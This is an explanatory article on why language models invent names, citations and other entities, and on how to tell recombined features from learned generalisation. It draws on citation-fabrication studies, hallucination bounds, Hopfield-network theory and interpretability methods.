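# Invented names and entities in language model outputs: recombined features or generalisation, and how to tell

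## What an invented entity is, and the two accounts of where it comes from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and they write by making that prediction over and over. They sometimes name scholars, journal articles, software packages or towns that do not exist. Researchers usually call these outputs "hallucinations", the general term for plausible falsehoods from a model, and treat them as a reliability problem. The outputs also raise the question of how a model produces them. An invented name still comes from something the model learned, and there are two quite different accounts of what that is.

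In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits an academic journal, came across a manuscript whose reference list credited him with a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", in the *European Educational Research Journal*, volume 20, issue 3, pages 279 to 296. Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he has published in that journal and works on those topics, but never wrote the article. A web search then turned up the same title with a different journal, a different year and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson has written with Piattoeva, but they did not write that article.

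An invented entity is a named person, work, product, place or event that a model presents as real but that does not exist.

### Where the boundary runs

A false claim about a real thing does not count as an invented entity. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, gave three different wrong dates. Kalai is a real person, so the model invented no entity. The paper also reports a test in which three chatbots were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. Both answers were wrong, but they are harder to classify because they could be read as naming two dissertations that nobody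 wrote or as misdescribing the one that Kalai did write.

Counting invented works requires a rule for separating them from real works cited with errors. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted a cited work as real if they could find an actual work that matched, or nearly matched, both its title and its authors. They counted a real article attributed to the wrong journal as a citation error. By that rule, the two dissertation titles are inventions. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of the works it cited and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon,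 Jarman and colleagues, 2025) made the same distinction for GPT-4o and found that 35 of 176 references were invented and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. Both kinds of failure often occur in the same reference list, so a count that combines them is a poor measure of invention.

The words "presents as real" exclude fiction. A chatbot that invents a detective's surname for a novelist has made no error. The words can also exclude invented references in an ordinary task. One of the reviews that Walters and Wilder collected included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources. With that note, the output does not present the references as real, although a student might delete the note.

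An invented reference may have come from a person rather than a language model. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a phantom paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a careless human may have started it, though Tay adds that the citing papers are of poor quality and their dates may also be wrong. The phantom paper shows what an invented entity looks like, but its uncertain origin makes it poor evidence of how models produce them. The dissertation titles are better evidence because Kalai and colleagues got them directly from the models, with no web search involved.

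Invented citations are common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their estimate for 2025 alone, which they call conservative, is 146,932 hallucinated citations. Newer models still invent references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports 195 fabricated works among 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, about 7%.

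### The composition account and the generalisation account

The usual explanation, which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the dominant framing, is that the model lacks the reference and outputs the most plausible substitute. The paper investigates whether training also contributes by rewarding answers that look well supported. Kalai and colleagues point to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". These explanations address why a model answers when it could decline, but leave open why it gives a particular answer and what makes that answer plausible.

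On the composition account, the model learned surnames, journal names, title words and turns of phrase as separate parts, and an invented entity is some of those parts put together. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper on the Williamson phantom in these terms, describing the phantom as a combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

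*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that do not exist, uses a program to compose non-existent terms in bulk. The program cuts up real words and joins the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". For entities, it takes structural patterns from real names and fills them with words from other real names, producing "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". These names sound slightly wrong, whereas the algebra, interaction and machine learning in DeepSeek's dissertation title fit together well. A plausible composition account must therefore include stored pairs as well as stored parts. The pairs are associations between parts that occurred together in training, such as an author and a journal or a topic and a method.

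On the generalisation account, the model learned a regularity of the domain, a constraint that whole entities of that kind obey, and the invented entity is what the constraint implies for the case at hand. The regularity has to go beyond the stored parts and pairs, and settle cases on which they give no guidance. (Khaliq, in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, a forum essay with three chatbots as co-authors, draws a similar line between recombined elements and papers that "should exist".)

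An artificial example makes the difference exact. Suppose a library labels each book with three digits, and the third is always the last digit of the sum of the first two. Of the 1,000 possible strings, 100 are valid labels, including 2-5-7 and 4-7-1. Suppose we then train a model on most of the valid labels but leave out 4-7-1.

A model that has only parts and pairs cannot reliably produce the missing label, 4-7-1. Its training data included a 4 in first place and a 7 in second place, but never the two together, because 4-7-1 is the only valid label that combines them. The pairing of the 4 with the final 1, and of the 7 with the final 1, is missing for the same reason. If the model starts with 4-7 anyway, it can only guess the last digit, and it will be right about one time in ten. It could easily produce 2-5-8, which is wrong because two and five make seven, since all three pairs in that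 string occur in genuine labels. The 2-5 occurs in 2-5-7, the 2 with the final 8 in 2-6-8, and the 5 with the final 8 in 3-5-8.

A model that has learned the rule, by contrast, completes 4-7 with a 1 and does not produce 2-5-8.

The accounts' predictions differ most for combinations that no stored part or pair supplies. Composition would produce guesses for these combinations and familiar-looking errors for other combinations, while generalisation would produce entities that satisfy the constraint in both cases. Real domains have such constraints. For example, the last digit of a book's ISBN is determined by all the digits before it.

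The Williamson phantom does not test the prediction. Williamson has published in the journal, works on the topics and has written with the co-author, so pairs that a model could have stored cover nearly everything in both versions. Longreads (2026), in an introduction to a *Nature* report on hallucinated citations, remarks that the volume and page numbers of such references may fit the supposed journal and date. A model could get the volume number from a rule, because a journal that publishes one volume a year has volume numbers that follow from the year, or from a stored association, because every genuine article from that year carried the same number. If a model repeatedly gave the right volume number when asked for articles dated later than anything in its training text, that would point to the rule.

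Both accounts can also become too easy to satisfy. In the *Nature* report, Kathryn Weber-Boer of the company Digital Science says that in some fabricated references every component is made up. A defender of composition can reply that the parts were smaller, perhaps syllables or word fragments. But if the parts can be any size, the account is true of any text, since all text consists of letters. Generalisation has the same weakness. If "titles are mostly noun phrases" counts as a regularity of the domain, every readable invention is a generalisation. A fair test has to fix the parts, the pairs and the regularity before anyone looks at the output.

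### Misrecall and default names

Some outputs look like inventions and have a duller origin.

Misrecall occurs when a model outputs a real entity in the wrong place or with some details corrupted. Most of the errors in titles and names that Walters and Wilder found in references to real works were minor, such as one author's initials attached to the next author on the list. Such errors are not invention, but with enough corruption a reference no longer matches its original under any reasonable rule. Tay notes that Williamson and Piattoeva published on related topics in 2019, and again in a book chapter in 2020. A phantom reference with both their names on it could be a corrupted copy of one of those works, rather than something the model assembled from separate parts or derived from a rule. To rule out misrecall, a researcher first has to search for similar real entities.

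A default name is an invented name that a model repeatedly reproduces whole, regardless of context. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on two such names, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, which appear as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors across hundreds of AI-generated documents. A default name may have first arisen by composition or by generalisation, but after many repetitions it behaves like a stored item. A test that counts each appearance as a new combination will therefore overstate how often the model composes names.

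Phantoms already on the web also make it harder to tell invention from copying. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the phantom paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it, so it was copying. An experimenter can easily switch off web search, but it is harder to rule out that a phantom appeared in the training text.

### Is the contrast a false one?

A sceptic can object that the two accounts are compatible. Composition is about how a model represents something, as an arrangement of parts, while generalisation is about which function the model computes, and so which outputs it gives for inputs it never met in training. For example, a model of the library labels might have one internal feature for each digit, add the two digits and write down the result. Its representation would consist of parts and its behaviour would generalise perfectly, so both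 accounts would be true of it.

There is evidence that the two properties are at least distinct, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured how regular neural networks' signalling systems are and how well those systems generalise to new combinations. Early in training, regularity strongly predicted generalisation. Later it no longer did, and a system could generalise even though it encoded the same element slightly differently from one signal to the next.

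The objection is correct about the weak sense of "composition", and it applies to much loose talk about recombination. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call the underlying mistake the re-description fallacy, in which someone describes what a model does in other words, such as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication, and takes this to settle a question about causes. "It recombines things it has seen" can be a redescription of the same kind, since it is true of a model whether or not it has learned the addition rule.

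The composition account claims that only parts and pairs determine the choice, while the generalisation account holds that a learned constraint also governs the whole entity. Suppose the model is about to write 3-7-0 and an experimenter changes the 3 to a 4 inside the model, midway through the computation. If a constraint governs the label, the last digit should become 1, even though 4-7-1 never occurred in training. If only parts and pairs are at work, nothing makes the last digit change to 1 in particular. The two accounts differ over how the digits depend on one another, though the digits may have the same internal representation in both cases.

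The correct account may well differ from one output to the next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's stored facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, from principles that unify many facts in one compact mechanism. On their reading of the evidence, both kinds of mechanism coexist in the same model, along with cruder heuristics, and the useful question is which of them the model uses in a given task. The answer could even differ within one invented reference, if the model produces the volume number by following a rule and the author's name by association.

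### Tools for looking inside a model

Millière and Buckner stress that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to identify a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Much of the evidence on invented entities therefore comes from examining the model's internals.

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A rare surname may take several tokens, so a model can write a surname that was not in its training data by joining familiar pieces. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in that space. Beckmann and Queloz describe the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature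 in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. In this example, the direction for "education" is (1, 0) and the direction for "data" is (0, 1). A passage about both produces the activation (1, 1). We measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the matching entries of the activation and the feature's direction, then adding the results, which gives 1 for both education and data.

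Suppose the model also stores a feature for "volcanoes". The layer has only two dimensions, so this feature gets a direction between the other two, say (0.6, 0.8). The passage about education and data then scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for volcanoes, more than for either of its real topics, although it doesn't mention volcanoes. This is called superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. The example exaggerates the interference, since in a large model most features are inactive at any moment and the overlaps are usually much smaller.

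A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In the example, a probe for education could check whether the first number exceeds 0.5. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, and Millière and Buckner warn against inferring more. In their analogy, someone throws block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Similarly, finding "2021" in the activations before a model writes a volume number does not show that the volume number depends on the year.

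A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of properties, whereas a probe tests for one that the researcher chose in advance. The SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. A good SAE would rewrite (1, 1) as one unit of education plus one unit of data. But 1.4 units of volcanoes gives (0.84, 1.12), which is only 0.2 from the target and uses one latent instead of two. SAE training favours sums with fewer latents, so it can produce the wrong one, which is one reason for caution with feature dictionaries.

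Other methods change the computation itself. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The swap of a 3 for a 4 in the library label was an imaginary example of this. With citations, a researcher could patch in the state for a different year and see whether the volume number changes to match.

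Steering adds or removes a direction while the model runs. Removing education from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and we can then see what the model writes from there. In the best-known demonstration, researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it said it was the bridge.

"Attribution" has two meanings in this literature. An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to an output in a single run of the model, and through which other features. For an invented article, it might show separate paths from the topic to the author and from the year to the volume. Training-data attribution estimates which training texts made the output more likely. For a reference that appears invented, those texts might be several papers that each share one detail with it, or many papers that share only its pattern. They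 might also include a page that contained the whole reference, in which case the model did not invent it.

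## What theory says about entities a model has never seen

No training text mentions every person, paper or town, so a language model has to give some probability to items missing from its training data. A statistical argument that doesn't depend on the model's internals addresses how often the model must then be wrong. A separate theory, from the physics of memory networks, describes how a system can arrive at items it never stored.

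### Why a well-calibrated model must sometimes be wrong

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) bases the statistical argument on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have, on average, that probability in the language it learned from. This is a weak requirement. If one of four statements makes up 70% of the language and the other three make up 10% each, a model that gives all four 25% is calibrated, because their actual probabilities average 25%.

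We also need to know how much the training text has missed. If the text consists of true statements drawn at random, the share that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next true statement will be new, known as the Good-Turing estimate. It works because any of the statements could equally well have been drawn last, and a statement drawn last would have been new only if it occurs nowhere else in the text.

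If 20% of the statements in the training data occur only once, about 20% of future true statements will be new, and a calibrated model has to put roughly that much probability, or more, on statements that weren't in that data. The data doesn't show which of these are true. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

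Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For birthdays, their bound holds with at least 99% probability and reads:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples that are the only one about a particular person, and δ measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives more than a set probability, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, minus δ. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate with these numbers is at most about 20.1%.

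Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If the model gave its favoured answers too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later training can increase δ. With δ at 10%, the floor drops to 8%, and above 18% there is no floor. A model that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. They therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

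The same argument applies to invented works. A question about the title of an obscure dissertation has far more than 364 plausible wrong answers, and nearly all of them are titles of works that nobody wrote.

### What the bound assumes

The argument applies only to facts that a model can't work out. Kalai and Vempala call these arbitrary facts, and in the simplest version they assume that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. One of their examples is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. The argument doesn't apply to inequalities such as 17 < 124,398, because a model that has learned how numbers work can write a true one that nobody has written before. Some facts are partly predictable. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn their habits, and the bound gets weaker.

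The assumption excludes the cases in which generalisation would do best. In the library example, suppose training covers 90 of the 100 valid labels. That leaves 910 unseen strings, ten of which are valid. If all unseen strings are equally likely to be valid, each has a chance of about 1%. But a model that has learned to add the first two digits can put probability on just the ten valid ones, and so produce new labels without making errors.

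Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much depends on this assumption. They don't require calibration, only that the model give some probability to statements outside its training text. If truths are rare and unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, some hallucination is almost certain. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, since there are so many of them, and one that concentrates it on a few has no basis for selecting the true ones.

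Das and Srivastava also ran a small test with n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the previous few, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each new text could be a review. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. But we can infer little from this about a model that has learned a rule, because an n-gram model stores only short runs of words and so is about as close to pure composition as a model can get.

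Kalai and Vempala's bound favours neither composition nor generalisation. To show that the bound can't be much higher, they describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises the training facts and otherwise picks an unseen plausible statement at random. The algorithm starts with a complete list of plausible statements, so it doesn't need to join parts or follow rules of the domain. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a model gets from all possible strings to the plausible ones, which is where the composition and generalisation accounts differ.

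The theory doesn't explain invented references well. Kalai and Vempala point out that most papers turn up many times in training text, in other papers, on CVs and in indexes. Few references occur only once, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. If 2% of references occurred only once, for example, the floor on the rate of invention would be at most 2%, while Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 had fabricated 18% of the works it cited. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 had gone through further training and was answering requests on particular topics, but a floor that low can't explain the invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model's parameters have to store much more than titles.

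### Can more data make the errors negligible?

Some researchers have argued that every possible language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They use a result from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can do in principle. The result is that one can construct a set of questions and correct answers for which every program gets infinitely many answers wrong.

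Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but reply that infinitely many questions can still be very rare, even taken together. Suppose we pick a whole number at random, where 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, 3 has probability 1/8 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 10, but the chance of picking one of them is less than 0.1%. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and no errors in it, a suitable algorithm can make the chance of a wrong answer as small as we like. They assume nothing about the grammar of the language or about which answers are correct. We do need some information about how long the questions tend to be if we want to know in advance how much data is enough.

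Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a rote memoriser, which looks up each question in its training data and returns an empty answer if the question isn't there. To do well, it must have seen nearly every question it is likely to be asked, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters. They also show that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the language.

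This result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. Once training covers nearly every question, hardly any facts occur only once, and their lower bound on errors drops close to zero. Until then, the rote memoriser invents nothing because it leaves new questions blank, which makes it poorly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the real distribution, and facts are missing only because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues are therefore not quite right to place that work outside their scope as concerning training data that differ from the real world.

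The exponential growth matters for invented entities because a model that answers new questions well after a realistic amount of training must be using regularities of language. This doesn't show that any particular invented name comes from one of those regularities.

### Stable mixtures in a memory network

None of these results explains why a model produces one unseen item rather than another. The theory of associative memory offers a mechanism, but for other kinds of network. An associative memory recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged version of it.

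The classic example is the Hopfield network. A pattern sets each of the network's N units to +1 or −1. To store several patterns, we multiply the values of each pair of units in each pattern, add up the products across patterns and divide by N. This gives the strength of the connection between the two units, which is positive if they usually have the same value. To recall a pattern, we start from some setting and update the units one at a time. Each unit adds up the values of the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total. A pattern is stable if updating it changes no unit.

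Such a network also has stable patterns that nobody stored. Suppose it has 400 units, in four blocks of 100, and we store the patterns A, B and C:

| Pattern | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | − |
| B | + | + | − | + |
| C | + | − | + | + |
| Majority | + | + | + | + |

The overlap of two patterns is the share of units on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. Any two of the stored patterns A, B and C agree on half the units, so their overlap is zero. The majority pattern gives each unit the value it has in at least two of the three stored patterns. It agrees with each stored pattern on three of the four blocks, so its overlap with each is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

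If we start the network in the majority pattern, each unit's total is the sum of its values in A, B and C, each multiplied by that overlap of one half. This gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 in block 1, −1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 in block 4, and also 1/2 in blocks 2 and 3. (The exact totals are 0.0075 lower, because each total excludes the unit's own value.) All the totals are positive, so every unit stays at +1 and the pattern is stable. It is less stable than a stored pattern, whose totals are all about 1 in size, so a smaller disturbance can flip most of its units.

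Large random patterns behave the same way. Three such patterns all agree on about a quarter of the units. On each of the other units, one pattern differs from the other two, so the majority matches any given pattern on about three quarters of the units. Mixtures of five or seven patterns can also be stable, but mixtures of two cannot, because there is no majority where the two disagree.

The majority pattern is composition in its simplest form, because it depends only on the three stored patterns, which share no rule. Someone who checked only for stability would count it as a memory. Physicists call such patterns spurious states and long regarded them as faults.

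### When the unseen combinations are correct

Real papers and names have more in common than random patterns do. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) introduced a Hopfield network for data with shared hidden features. Each pattern it stores is the result of a weighted vote among these features, which are themselves random patterns. Given enough examples, the features also become stable, even though the network never stored them.

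Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, simulated networks of 32,000 units with increasing numbers of training examples. With few examples, the network stores each one. A Hopfield network can store only about 0.138 random patterns per unit, and as examples accumulate, this network loses them while the hidden features become stable. With still more examples, the training examples become stable again, and so, at about the same point, do new combinations of the same features that the network has never seen. Kalaj and colleagues explain these combinations as mixtures, like the majority pattern above, except that the network mixes features rather than whole examples. Combinations of more features need more training examples to become stable.

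Composition produces correct new items here only because the domain allows every combination of features. No combination is like 2-5-8, the library label that breaks the addition rule despite being made of familiar pairs. If valid patterns had to contain exactly five features, a network at this stage should still have stable but invalid mixtures of three, since those need fewer examples. The result therefore shows that composition can be enough for generalisation in a permissive domain, but not whether it is enough in one with constraints. The result is also about stability, since Kalaj and colleagues started the network in an unseen combination and checked that it stayed there, which is easier than producing the combination unprompted.

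Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, go through a similar sequence. According to *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), they produce spurious samples just as they begin to move from copying their training data to generalising. A spurious sample matches no training example, but many nearby starting points lead to it. In a toy example from *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a model trained on two data points returns those two points. With nine, it starts to produce new stable points, and with enough data all its samples lie close to the shape the data came from.

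"Generalised" has a weaker meaning here than in the generalisation account. If the training points cover a shape densely, a point halfway between two neighbours will also lie close to that shape, so the model can produce it without learning a rule. The origin of the spurious samples is also uncertain. *Memorization to Generalization* does not claim that they are mixtures of training examples. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cautions that they may not drive generalisation and may persist in models that already generalise fully, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

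### How far this applies to language models

A language model writes a name token by token, usually with some randomness at each step, rather than settling into a stable state as a Hopfield network does, so there is no reason to expect the 0.138N limit or the ban on mixtures of two to hold for it. A newer version of the Hopfield network is mathematically related to attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on other parts of the text, but Kalaj and colleagues say only that their transitions "might play a role" there. Some theories deal with language models more directly, including one that treats recall as a signal among noise and one about out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts that appeared separately in its training data.

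The memory networks are still a useful source of hypotheses. If language models behave similarly, their inventions in a thinly covered field should resemble a few identifiable sources, because the model is mixing whole examples. In a well-covered field, the inventions should combine common features freely and resemble no particular source. Spurious states also somewhat resemble default names such as Elena Vasquez, since in both cases many different starting points lead to the same invented item. This is only an analogy for now, and a default name could equally well be memorised from the training text.

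## The names and references that models invent

The most direct evidence on how models invent things is a large sample of their inventions. Researchers have collected invented references, personal names and software packages, and checked when models invent them, which parts repeat and which parts occur together. These counts can rule out the simplest versions of both the recombination and generalisation accounts, but they can't identify a mechanism.

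### When recall fails

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models (three of them repeat runs of a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on) for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. For each one, the automated service SourceVerify searched for a matching real work and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Smith and colleagues turned the comparison into a score from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic.

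They fitted a curve to the scores of 16 models of known size:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function (a sigmoid) that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a small and a large model, the curve gives these scores on two of the topics:

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
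|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as making the literature more than a thousand times larger. Model size and the amount of literature together explain about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size can still differ by as much as 0.23.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve with superposition. A fact that appears often in training leaves a strong signal, while the other facts stored in overlapping directions add noise. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, so it can recall facts with weaker signals. Another of their results fits this explanation. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had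 a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model also recalled less famous papers. They say that superposition motivates the curve but that the data don't favour it over other explanations. Any theory in which large models remember more and common facts are easier to remember would predict something similar.

The signal-to-noise model explains when a language model fails to recall a real reference, but not what it writes instead. To explain that, we have to look at the references themselves, which Smith and colleagues divide into three regimes along the curve.

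At the bottom of the curve, called the floor, models fill in templates. SourceVerify could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine political science references were misrecalled versions of one real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years attached. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and the name Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

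The surnames are only weak evidence of composition, although they look like its crudest form, in which the model fills an author slot with a common surname whatever the topic. First, Qwen3 8B ran at temperature 0, so it always wrote its most probable next token. It would write Smith every time even if Smith were only slightly more probable than 50 other surnames. Second, the two accounts differ little on surnames. No pattern in malaria research implies that an author is called Smith, so even a model that derived the title and year from rules would have to get the surname from somewhere else.

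In the middle of the curve, which Smith and colleagues call the ramp, models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama and could not verify 13%. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and 30% and 42% for the 8-billion one. The remaining 15% to 28% of each model's references matched a real work only in part. A partial match may be a real reference that the model corrupted, or an invented one that happens to overlap with an unrelated paper. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't separate these cases. This makes it hard to study invention in models that are just beginning to recall references reliably.

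Improvement slows among the highest-scoring models. GPT-5 scored 0.76, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, the highest of all. Rare topics remain hard even for these models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention.

The study is observational, so it did not vary how often a topic appeared in training while holding everything else fixed. Newer models may have both more parameters and better data. The number of works on a topic is also an ambiguous measure, because a large literature mentions its famous papers more often but also contains more papers to remember.

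Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his four co-authors compared the service with human raters, excluding his ratings. The service and the raters agreed on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, SourceVerify had failed to confirm a real paper, and it never accepted a fabricated one. Its errors therefore make models appear to fabricate slightly more references than they do, but there are too few errors to explain the differences between large and small models.

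### Names that come in pairs

Checking whether the parts of an invention depend on one another is more informative than finding a repeated surname, and default names offer a simple case. In *The Ghost Couple*, the preprint behind 404Media's report on Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Claude on prompts that asked for one, two or three fictional experts, with 30 prompts for each number. They also tested models from OpenAI and Google.

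Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez about two thirds of the time when it invented a single expert. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its responses, often alongside Lena Petrova when the prompt asked for two people. OpenAI's models used Elara Voss most often, and she was not regularly paired with any other name.

Because the prompts asked for fiction, these names are not invented entities in the strict sense. But the same names also appear elsewhere, presented as real people. On Zenodo, a repository for research papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records that claimed to come from two journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Eight Italian-sounding names appeared on exactly 17 papers each, which suggests that a program was rotating a fixed list of authors, so the records are not 1,655 separate inventions.

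To measure whether Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen go together, we can use total correlation. This is the gap between a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each whole combination, and the product of the probabilities of its parts:

total correlation = Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) log₂ [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / ( p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations and the result is in bits. It is zero if the parts are independent and positive otherwise.

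When asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of its 30 responses and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the names were independent, both would appear in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of responses. They actually appeared together in 23%. In numbers of responses, with the expected number in brackets:

| | With Marcus Chen | Without Marcus Chen |
|---|---|---|
| With Elena Vasquez | 7 (5.4) | 11 (12.6) |
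| Without Elena Vasquez | 2 (3.6) | 10 (8.4) |

The total correlation is about 0.04 bits. It would be 0.28 bits if Marcus Chen had always appeared with Elena Vasquez. Even independent names would average about 0.02 bits in a sample this small, because observed counts rarely match expected counts exactly.

A standard test of independence, Fisher's exact test, gives the same impression. If we scatter the nine Marcus Chen responses at random over the 30, at least seven of them land among the 18 Elena Vasquez responses about 19% of the time. Thirty prompts are therefore too few to show that this model links the two names. If the observed rates are the true ones, an experimenter would need about 135 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the link. (A cruder test, which only compares 23% with a fixed 18% and ignores the rest of the table, would need about 490.)

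The evidence is much stronger across all nine versions of Claude. If the names were independent, they would have appeared together about 13 times in total, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. They appeared together 26 times, which is far too many to be chance.

The doubling from 13 to 26 could still be an effect of the prompts, since every version received the same 30. Suppose each name appears in 40% of the responses to half of the prompts, independently of the other name, and never appears in responses to the other half. Each name then appears in 20% of all responses, so multiplying these rates gives an expected 4% of responses with both. But both names appear in 16% of the responses to the first half, which is 8% of the total. This is twice the expected number, even though the model never linked the names.

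The prompts differ in ways that could matter. Some asked only for names and fields, while others asked for a scene or the opening of a thriller, in which a character might appear only as "Dr. Chen". Brzozowski and Chung counted only full names. An experimenter could remove the problem by running each prompt many times and testing for independence within each prompt.

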